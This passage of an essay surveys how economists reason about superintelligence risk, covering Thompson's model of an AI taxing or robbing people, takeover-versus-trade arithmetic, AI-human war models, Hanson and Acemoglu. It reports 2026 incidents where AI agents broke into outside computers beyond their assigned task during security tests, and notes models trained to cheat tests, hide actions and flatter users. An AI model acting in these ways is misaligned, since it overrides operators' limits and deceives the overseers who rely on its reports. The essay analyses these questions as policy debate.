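Gans made a different argument after the September 2025 workshop where Jones and Chevalier had disagreed about safety spending. Many people he met there, mostly from Silicon Valley, feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone to avoid being switched off. Gans replied that people who value AI too highly even to slow it down are no threat to it, so it has no need to kill them. He thought the danger would arise only if AI stopped being economically valuable to people. He worried more about malicious people using AI before it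 became superintelligent.

People can value AI as a whole and still threaten a particular system. Companies replace their models every few months, and they would retrain or delete one that pursued its own goals. Yudkowsky described such a case in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he wrote, the company would call it a failure and build another. A system that stopped working for people would also meet Gans's condition for danger, because it would no longer be valuable to them.

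Gans's premise has weakened since Amodei and Altman came out in favour of a slower pace, although neither wants to give AI up.

The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would harm people only out of fear, but the AI in Gans's earlier paper would do so to get the steel they own.

### Taxing people instead of robbing them

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, starts from that motive in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which he first posted in November 2025. He grants most of the pessimists' assumptions. His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare, wants as much as it can get, and is strong enough to control any helpers it creates, so Gans's argument doesn't apply to it. It wants to make paperclips from zinc, which people own.

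If governments can still punish the AI, it trades rather than steals as long as their threat is credible, meaning that punishing a theft would harm people less than tolerating it. If no government is strong enough to punish them but several superintelligences compete, people can move their production from one to another. An AI that takes everything drives people away, so a patient AI takes less.

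Thompson then removes the rivals. A single AI rules everyone, and nobody can leave. It can take everything this year, but people who have lost everything have little reason to produce zinc next year. Let S be what it gains from taking everything, s the smaller amount it can take in each later year, and T what it could collect every year by taxing people lightly enough that they keep working. If δ is the value it puts on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne today, taxing is better when

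T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δ × s ÷ (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S at 100 tonnes, T at 40 and s at 10, the AI taxes people if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be at least that patient, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He borrows this reasoning from the political economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has a stake in his subjects' prosperity.

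In the worst case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people and has no stake in their future. Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa to argue that people would then produce only what they need to live, leaving almost nothing to steal. An AI that wanted more zinc would have to pay for it in advance, and one too impatient to wait for delivery would leave people alone.

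Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an AI that cares little about the future. He therefore objects to a proposal from several safety researchers to train AIs to care only about the near term, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. In his model, a powerful AI trained this way would steal from people.

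In Thompson's result, people survive under the lone ruler but permanently lose control of their future, which is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition. He accepts that the same logic applies to slavery, with the AI providing food, health care and education to the extent that they raise output.

The result also depends on the AI needing something that people make. Thompson thinks it would, because even if it could produce zinc more efficiently than people, it would have better uses for its time, such as designing spacecraft. If the AI needs nothing from people, he suggests they could pay it to limit the damage it does. But people can't pay the AI if they have nothing it wants, and if they do have something it wants, the AI could take it instead.

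### When taking beats trading

Thompson's point about spacecraft is an application of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs six hours to make 10 hot dogs and four to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both still have 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

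Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage, but says it assumes that both sides continue to exist. It does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work of many was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* put the number of horses in the United States at about 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959.

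An example with invented numbers helps show when a superintelligence would stop trading with people. Suppose the people of a region produce goods worth $100 billion a year to the AI and need $40 billion of that to live on. Trade can then earn the AI at most $60 billion a year. It could instead seize the land and fill it with machines that earn $30 billion a year after running costs, at a one-time cost of $300 billion for the fighting and the machines. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar a year forever is worth $20 today, so trading is worth up to $1,200 billion and seizing the land is worth 20 × $30 billion − $300 billion = $300 billion.

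Now suppose that what people produce loses value because machines elsewhere make the same goods more cheaply, but people still need as much to live on.

| Yearly value of what people produce | Value of trading | Value of taking | AI's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1,200 billion | $300 billion | Trade |
| $70 billion | $600 billion | $300 billion | Trade |
| $55 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion | Either |
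| $50 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion | Take |
| $40 billion | $0 | $300 billion | Take |

The AI switches when output falls below $55 billion, although people still produce over a third more than they consume. They are in danger once their land would earn more without them, even if they are still useful. The switch comes sooner if they insist on more than a bare living.

Thompson found that a patient, long-lived AI has less reason to steal, but in this example patience makes the AI more likely to take the land. In his model, the AI gains from stealing immediately and loses later, whereas here it loses from the fight first and then gains from the land forever. At a discount rate of 1%, the AI switches from trading to taking the land when output falls below $67 billion. At 10%, it keeps trading as long as people produce more than they need.

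How far the value of human work would fall is uncertain. In a discussion under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that if AIs were perfect substitutes for people and cheaper, it would make sense to spend the resources that keep people alive on more AI labour. Another called this "a very big if", since a machine that is better at a narrowly defined task can't necessarily do the whole job. Korinek and Suh's long tail of tasks that machines can't do would also keep human work valuable for a time. But human help could be worth less than nothing if it wasted more than it produced. A reader of the post about horses gave the example of a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

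### Who can defend their property

At a 5% discount rate, the AI in the example would never take the land if people could make doing so cost more than $600 billion, however little they produced. Ricardo's model implicitly gives countries this kind of protection, because each can refuse to trade and support itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes an English dictator who conquers Portugal instead of trading with it. He would still give each country the work it does best, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted.

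Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had skipped this step. In a comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on LessWrong, one of them argued that killing people for a tiny gain makes sense only if it has no downside, and doubted that this would be true. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a superintelligence could secretly build microscopic weapons that killed everyone before anyone could respond. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that classic arguments for catastrophe assume an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways, and that without this assumption the AI's choice becomes much more complicated. The two sides therefore disagree more about how powerful the AI would be than about economics.

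AIs and humans might go to war even if both would lose resources by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of why countries fight to AIs about as powerful as humanity. Suppose the two sides are quarrelling over resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each side can expect 40 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, which is likely when nobody can measure an AI's abilities accurately.

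They may also fight because the AI is getting stronger. If its chance of winning will soon be 90%, it will then expect to get 80 from war, so people could keep at most 20 in a peaceful deal. The AI might promise not to demand more, but nothing would hold it to that promise, so people would do better to fight now for an expected 40. Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. He says his model doesn't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on an anthill.

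Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Many small, profitable deals would then give people and AIs a reason to keep the peace. By contrast, Gans suggested in 2017 that his model might support proposals to bar AIs from owning property. Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights are "not a panacea". In the example above, rights would help while people's output was worth more than $55 billion. Below that, the AI would gain by breaking the law unless someone could still enforce it.

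### Hanson's competitors and descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, trusts the law to prevent much of the harm. In 2019 he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later. He did not change his mind after GPT-4 was released. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), published a month later, he predicted that AI would develop under something like ordinary capitalism. Many firms would supply competing AIs, test them constantly and pay for most of their failures. The worst failures would resemble a manager stealing from a firm's owners, or a military coup. He was willing to extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where failures might harm outsiders.

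The tests have proved less protective than he expected. The break-ins of 2026 happened during security tests, so the testing itself harmed outsiders.

Hanson's best argument is that AIs would have the same reason to respect human property that the strong usually have to leave the weak alone. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings. In his view, economists explain why they don't mainly by the threat of punishment, rather than by kindness, and by the fear that one successful grab would make the next one easier, with the first robbers as its victims. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi discusses this idea and a difficult case for it, the British settlers in Tasmania. The settlers took the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians and killed many of them, but their own property stayed safe because everyone could see the line between settler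 and native. AIs could draw a similar line around humans. But an AI that expects newer models to surpass it within months has more reason than a settler to worry that it will be treated the same way.

Hanson also opposes enslaving AIs that might resent it. Because anyone can copy an AI, he expects AI wages to stay close to the cost of running the machines. People would therefore give up little by letting AIs own themselves, and people could live well on income from land, patents and shares.

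Those assets could become enormously valuable. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects that the world economy may one day double every few months. If it doubled every three months, it would be a million times larger after five years, and people could be rich with a tiny share of it. But they would have to keep that share. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson hopes that outdated minds could retire on their investments, but calls such hopes "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years does now. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, describes in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* how people's property rights could erode without any sudden seizure of power.

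Hanson also argues that people should mind less if AIs do replace them. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he describes AIs as humanity's descendants and not an invading species, since they learn human art, law, humour and love of liberty from us. He compares fearing them to banning people from leaving Earth in case those living in space one day outnumber those who stayed behind. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says he means the word literally, because evolution works on anything that causes similar things to exist in future, and culture now shapes people more than DNA does. He adds on the same blog that future humans will also have values that today's people would dislike.

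Readers replied that Hanson had not explained why anyone should care about AIs as descendants. Most people care about their children and friends, and about creatures that experience life as they do. His comparison of AIs with future humans also leaves out that children seldom kill their parents to take their land. He doesn't expect AIs to do so either, but he bases this on his argument about law and retirees, so calling AIs descendants adds no evidence for it.

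## What did Daron Acemoglu come to accept?

Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI companies are close to building the kind of machine that Gans, Thompson and Hanson argue about, one that could overpower everyone. In 2021 he told readers to worry about AI's present harms, not superintelligence. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, for work on how institutions make countries rich or poor, and became the best-known economist to dispute the AI industry's forecasts. In September 2026, after AI systems had attacked outside computers, he accepted that the systems themselves were misbehaving and blamed the way companies train them.

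### Why he expects so little growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. The method is based on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. For example, if deliveries make up 2% of the economy and become 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.2%.

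Acemoglu estimated from earlier studies that AI could do or speed up about 20% of work tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the total, within ten years. In experiments with writers and customer-service staff, AI had saved about 27% of labour costs, or roughly 14.4% of total costs, since firms also pay for buildings and equipment. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

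He then lowered the figure to 0.53%. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because anyone can tell whether the result is good. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder to learn, because much depends on the patient and there may be no clear measure of success to learn from.

Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise productivity by about 0.05% a year and GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to an *MIT Technology Review* profile quoted by the blogger Greenspun (2025). The GDP gain is larger because firms also invest in new equipment. Cowen's forecast of half a percentage point a year is several times larger.

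The formula can give much larger effects. The first row below is Acemoglu's estimate before he adjusted for hard tasks. The other rows are hypothetical and show how the result changes with the inputs.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

Someone who expects AI to do half of all work at half the cost can use Acemoglu's method and forecast a boom. His inputs came from studies of models available in 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. He also left out the possibility that AI might transform science, because he thought such large advances unlikely within ten years. The growth explosion Korinek describes depends on that possibility, so the two economists disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about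 how to add up the gains.

Acemoglu has largely kept to this view. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI", and reported his opinion that AI was not yet great at hard tasks. That opinion was out of date for programming and mathematics, and for hacking too if Jones was right about Mythos. But a computer can often check whether a program runs or a hack has succeeded, so these successes are weaker evidence of AI's ability at the tasks Acemoglu had defined as hard.

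### Good advice that destroys knowledge

Acemoglu takes seriously one large-scale disaster from AI, which is that it could wear away the knowledge people share. He modelled how this could happen in a 2026 paper with Kong and the MIT computer scientist Asuman Ozdaglar.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who works out why a patient isn't recovering learns about that patient and also a little about the disease. Other doctors benefit from what she learns about the disease, but she gets no reward for it. If an AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to investigate, and if she doesn't, other doctors lose what she would have learned about the disease.

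Suppose the stock of shared knowledge is 100 units, 10% of it goes out of date each year, and people's own efforts add 10 units a year, so the stock stays constant. If AI advice halves those efforts, only 5 units are added each year and the stock shrinks towards 50. But shared knowledge also makes a person's own investigation more useful, so as the stock shrinks, people investigate even less. If their effort falls sharply enough, the stock can fall to almost nothing, even though everyone still gets excellent advice about their own case.

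A more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. Up to a point, better advice improves decisions more than it harms learning, but beyond that point the harm is larger. The model supports limiting how precise personalised advice may be. It also supports better ways of pooling what individuals learn, which help in every case.

The result requires an AI that can replace people's efforts but not their discoveries. If AI can itself add to general knowledge, as Korinek's models of automated research assume, that knowledge need not shrink. Whether the collapse would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether people could rebuild. They could restrict the AI, but learning would bring them little benefit at first because they would have so little knowledge to build on.

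The Harvard economist Rodrik shares Acemoglu's worry. *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (Rodrik, 2026) called the displacement of human thought a greater risk than the loss of jobs. Rodrik takes the technology's abilities seriously, writing that AI could now do things he had never expected to see in his lifetime.

In a Project Syndicate article that MIT News summarises, Acemoglu called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced". He added that the risk was "not only (or even mainly)" that superintelligent machines would rule over people. He was more concerned that AI would undermine people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge. His 2021 article had dismissed superintelligence altogether, but in this one he allowed that it could be a small part of the threat.

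### What he signed

Acemoglu appears to have signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, since press reports of the launch listed him. The call was for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The institute counted eight Nobel laureates among almost 65,000 signatories.

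Acemoglu's signature would be weak evidence that he had come to fear extinction. The statement warned of economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties as well as extinction, and a signatory gives up little by supporting a ban on something that nobody is about to build. The statement's demand for public consent also matches what he has said since. In October 2026, in one of a series of questions about AI that Gans reproduced, he argued that if AI is even half as important as people say, democratic institutions have to decide its direction.

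He listed four reasons others give for leaving the decision to experts: politics is too polarised, voters don't understand AI, competition will keep companies in check, and the companies' leaders are enlightened. He found much of this unconvincing. On polarisation, he replied that societies can overcome it and that big decisions sometimes bring them together.

Acemoglu also signed the July 2026 appeal "We Must Act Now". According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he told the organisers that AI urgently needed redirecting to serve workers and society. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes him as calling the focus on AGI "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He had been making that argument for years. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the blogger Noah Smith identified the appeal's call to steer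 AI towards complementing people as the main idea of *Power and Progress*, the 2023 book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The other signatories had therefore moved towards Acemoglu's position at least as much as he had towards theirs.

### Distorted intelligence

In 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers saw the first known case as a real loss of control. Acemoglu (2026), in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, agreed that the models were acting against human intentions. He wrote that safety staff at the two companies had either resigned or "finally" admitted that the AI race was irresponsible.

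He then asked whose intentions the companies had in mind. He pointed out that the interests of AI executives differ from those of American workers and of people in poor countries. Korinek and Balwit had raised the same issue in *Aligned with Whom?* Acemoglu kept this question separate from the problem of stopping a superintelligent AI from escaping control. He called both important, and in the Norwegian translation he describes the control problem as the more pressing.

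Acemoglu begins his explanation of the break-ins with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many approaches and the successful ones become more likely. Companies define success by numbers such as user satisfaction, how long users stay, or how many test problems the model solves. A model trained this way may learn to cheat on the test, hide what it did, flatter users, or sound confident when it is wrong. He compares this with social media, where companies that pursued growth and a few narrow measures ended up harming society.

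He also suspects that such training damages the rest of the model. Companies adjust one large model for task after task, rather than building separate tools for programming, law or mathematics. Each round may cause overfitting, in which the model learns to score well on a particular test, much as a student can memorise old exam papers. The adjustments may also change its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can predict. Acemoglu concedes that outsiders cannot know whether this is happening, because the models are so complex and the companies disclose so little.

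If he is right, the companies are building "a brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more often as people demand more of it. He compares AI to a car with a powerful engine and faulty steering and brakes. Many people, he says, instead see the break-ins as the work of a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. Agenda Magasin's Norwegian translation, *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan styres og bremses* (2026), takes its title from his comparison.

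The evidence he cites fits only part of this account. In the logs of the OpenAI incident, agents noted that the attack went beyond their assigned task, then carried on because they saw no other way to complete it and other agents were doing the same. Anthropic attributed its own incidents to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the single-minded pursuit of a task. In both cases the systems pursued a narrow goal too hard, as Acemoglu says, but neither company's evidence describes a system that was falling apart. An overfitted model fails in unfamiliar situations, whereas these models coped with unfamiliar computers well enough to break into them.

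The distinction matters for forecasting. If AI systems are brittle, they will break down more often as people demand more of them, and will probably stay too clumsy to cause a disaster. If their goals are badly specified, more capable systems will find more ways to reach them that nobody thought to forbid.

### Gans's reply

Joshua Gans made a similar objection in October, when he answered each of Acemoglu's questions on Twitter. Acemoglu had asked whether the problem was superintelligence or distorted intelligence, and Gans replied that it could be "super AND distorted". He pointed out that a system pursuing a badly specified measure by unauthorised means is the traditional concern of AI safety researchers and the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip maker.

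Acemoglu's car analogy illustrates Gans's point well. Faulty brakes are more dangerous in a faster car, and they don't prevent the manufacturer from fitting a stronger engine.

Acemoglu had also argued that people confuse intelligence with autonomous pursuit of a goal. He wrote that plants and insects also pursue goals, while intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings. This definition is reasonable but provides little reassurance, because something can do enormous harm without being intelligent, as a virus can.

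Gans agreed with Acemoglu that the question "which humans?" was important. In machine learning, he wrote, a person always chooses the objective, and the people who rate a model's answers during training build their own judgement into the model. Users mostly don't mind, but sometimes they may not notice. He mentioned the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic had written a constitution for its models without anything like a public convention.

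They disagreed most about the remedy, which was to build walls that would confine AI to safe uses. Gans said these walls would treat AI more like a laboratory-made pathogen than a tool for everyone. He thought they could probably be built but would let only a small group experiment, and he preferred to deal with harms as they appear. He also found it odd that Acemoglu recommended them, because Acemoglu's latest book laments such top-down engineering when governments apply it to people.

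Much of this disagreement depends on how much AI is worth. If AI raises GDP by only 1.6% in ten years, Jones's stopping rule allows a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 4,000, so even a small chance of disaster would justify strict confinement. Someone who expects far larger gains, as Gans may, would expect to lose much more by confining AI. Acemoglu's low growth estimate therefore supports caution, although critics of AI companies more often use it to argue that there is little to worry about.

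Confinement would also not fix the fault that Acemoglu describes. A model built only for programming would still learn from a score, and it could still cheat to raise it. Confinement would limit the damage from cheating if the confinement held, but in the 2026 tests it did not.

### How much of this is new

Acemoglu's explanation is mostly one he already held. In 2021 he blamed the harms of AI on what companies chose to do with it, and in 2026 he blamed the misbehaviour of AI agents on what companies chose to reward. He and Lensman had used a model to argue for going slowly well before the break-ins. He still considers the pursuit of AGI the wrong priority, as he told Fortune (2026) in February. He also said then that AI was already causing job losses. According to figures in the article, a little over 50,000 of the 1.2 million layoffs in 2025, or about 4%, were attributed to AI.

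Acemoglu also did not become generally more alarmed in the months before the September article. In August, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as frustrated with the AI debate and its "tendency to escalate everything".

In *Harms of AI* the systems did what their owners wanted, but in 2026 Acemoglu accepted that a system can do serious harm that its owner did not want. He also stopped telling readers to ignore superintelligence and said it was important to keep it under control. The incidents seem to have caused the first change, since he cites them as his evidence. The second may have come earlier, if he signed the call for a ban in 2025.

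Acemoglu has not accepted that superintelligence is near, and he has published no probability of catastrophe. He writes that he sees no convincing sign that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. Experience could refute this claim. Amodei's slowdown would give companies time to improve training and monitoring, and if stronger models kept attacking computers they had been told to leave alone, Acemoglu's explanation would be hard to defend.

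## Where does the profession as a whole stand?

Jones, Korinek, Cowen and Acemoglu have all written at length about powerful AI, but most other economists have not. The best evidence of what the rest think comes from surveys, a standing panel of leading economists, and statements signed by large groups. Almost all of this evidence is about growth and jobs.

### Five groups and one forecast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups how AI would change the American economy by 2030 and by 2050. The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took about eight hours, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

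Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

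They then forecast economic growth taking everything into account, and again supposing that each of the three descriptions in turn came true. These are the median forecasts of yearly growth, overall and with rapid AI:

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
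| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The AI experts are the company employees and policy researchers combined. They and the economists both expect annual economic growth of 2.5% this decade, about half a percentage point above most official forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, the two groups' combined median forecast is about 4% by the late 2040s, but the economists alone expect 3.5% and the AI experts 5.3%. After 25 years, an economy growing at 5.3% would be about 50% larger than one growing at 3.5%.

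Both figures are still far below the 20% to 30% that Growiec and Prettner expect. The typical economist thinks that if machines became better than people at most work, growth would be slightly slower than in the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973, when the American economy grew by about 4% a year.

The gap between economists and people who work on AI looks much wider in other sources. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes published forecasts collected by the economist Tom Cunningham. Almost all the economists expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3% a year, while AI insiders expect much more, in some cases 30%. The gap is probably wider there because Cunningham collected forecasts people had chosen to publish, and an insider who expects 30% growth has more reason to write about it than one who expects 3%. Karger and colleagues picked company employees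 at random, though only 27 ended up in the sample.

Cunningham concluded that the two camps disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues found the reverse among their economists. Most of the spread in the forecasts of growth for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. About 16% came from disagreement over what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement over how able AI would become. Karger and colleagues concede that the three descriptions may be too coarse to pick up the most extreme beliefs about AI, so Cunningham could still be right about the people on his list.

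A second panel, which answered some of the same questions in February 2026, supports the finding that economists' views of AI and of growth are only weakly related. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Yet the panel expected, if anything, slightly less growth from rapid AI by 2030 (3.0% instead of 3.3%). Some of the difference may be due to who took part.

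The main survey's results also depend on who took part. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 (3%) finished. The economists who finished were younger, more likely to be European and less often cited than those invited, and only two belonged to the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Adjusting for experience and continent barely changed the results, but no adjustment can correct for whatever made these people willing to spend a working day on questions about AI.

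### The question nobody asked

Karger and colleagues report forecasts of 15 outcomes, including unemployment, wealth inequality, life satisfaction and AI's share of electricity use, but no catastrophes. They also asked about six policies, none meant to make AI safer. One would spend about $120 billion a year on speeding up AI. The policy closest to a restraint on AI was a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, which 46% of the economists opposed. It resembles Jones's proposed tax on chips, except that the revenue would go to consumers instead of safety research.

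Some economists raised the subject anyway when they explained their forecasts. One wrote that if AI improved faster than people's ability to control it, a large war, an engineered disease or some other disaster could destroy most of civilisation and reduce growth to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the survey, lists existential risk, social collapse and war among the extreme outcomes that some economists mentioned in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. It gives no count, so these comments show that the idea is familiar but not how common it is.

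The growth forecasts give indirect evidence of how likely economists think extinction is. Each person gave a growth rate that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high. For the late 2040s with rapid AI, the median economist's figure was 1.0%. Anyone who thought extinction by then was more than 10% likely should have given a far lower figure, or found the question impossible to answer. So the typical economist in the sample either considers extinction less than 10% likely, even with rapid AI, or ignored futures in which humanity is extinct. The median was only 0.4% when the forecast didn't assume rapid AI, which suggests that most didn't expect rapid AI to make a deep slump more likely.

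Those answers are compatible with considerable worry about catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median estimate of AI researchers in one version of the survey Jones cites, could have given them.

### Why one free task adds so little

The economists' most common reason for expecting ordinary growth even from highly capable AI was that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to do so noticeably. Others cited shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Jones and several other growth theorists add that bottlenecks would limit growth even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow.

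Suppose a builder spends $100,000 on the plans and paperwork for each house and $400,000 on construction. With $100 million a year, she builds 200 houses. If AI makes the plans and paperwork free, the same money builds 250. That is 25% more, and better AI planning can't raise output any further because construction still costs $400,000 per house. If the change takes 15 years to spread, it adds about 1.5% a year to the builder's growth and then stops.

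A robot that halved the cost of construction would do far more. If plans were free and construction cost $200,000 a house, the builder could put up 500 houses.

The same arithmetic works for a whole economy. If AI makes free all the tasks that take up a share s of today's spending, and the money and workers move to the tasks that remain, output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − s).

| Share of spending on tasks that AI makes free | Output afterwards | Extra growth a year if it takes 15 years |
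|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times as large | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 67% | 3 times | 7.6% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% |

The first row is Jones's example of infinite software, which he says would make Americans only 2% richer. The table also shows why intelligent people can disagree so much about growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI would add from 0.1% to 30% a year to growth over the next decade. Automating nine-tenths of all tasks instead of half raises the gain from a doubling to a tenfold increase, so people who differ modestly about the last difficult jobs can reach very different growth forecasts.

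In 2026, Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti used this reasoning, which they call "weak links", in a model where AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including inventing things. They fitted it to data on several decades of automation. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the model implies that output will be 4% higher by 2040, which is less than 0.3% a year, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

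That forecast assumes AI will automate tasks about as fast as past technologies did. If AI takes over tasks much faster than computers and industrial machines did, past data are a poor guide to the next decade. The results of Jones and Tonetti's simulations depend heavily on such assumptions, and under different ones growth passes 20% a year and keeps accelerating. In September, Jones also put his name to Anthropic's scenarios, the most extreme of which has growth of 15.4% a year.

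The economist Ben Moll and Google's Alexander Imas gave the fullest defence of the moderate view that month in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI and think its abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% or 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they decline to call it a forecast. They have also bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year up to 2033.

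They first ask readers to estimate, before thinking about growth rates, how much richer people will be in 15 years. An answer of "twice as rich", which sounds like a lot, implies growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion if machines replace workers everywhere. But they list five conditions that would all have to hold:

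- AI automates work quickly and in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI has automated, instead of on goods that need scarce materials or a human being.
- Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- No cyberattacks that use AI destroy a significant amount of wealth.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

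If each of the five conditions had a 60% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be only 8%. But the conditions aren't independent. An AI that could automate research would probably also be good at designing robots and persuading firms to use them, so the true chance would be higher than 8%.

The condition about customers has received less attention than the rest. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle notes that nearly all economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what they would want it for. She compares Anthropic's extreme scenario with the growth that took China from poverty to high technology over a quarter of a century. China could copy goods that richer countries already made and wanted, whereas Americans in the scenario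 would have to find something new to buy every year.

Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where machines already write most of the code, to hospitals and building sites. Insiders could reply that economists extrapolate too, from the past. Two centuries without sustained double-digit growth in a rich country are good evidence about technologies that still needed people, but weaker evidence about one that might not.

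### Slow growth and sudden damage

Even if rapid AI progress only returns growth to the level of the 1960s, as in these forecasts, AI could still be catastrophic. The arguments for slow growth have little to do with whether AI is dangerous, and one of them assumes that it is. Moll and Imas's condition about cyberattacks means that growth could be slow because AI had done serious harm.

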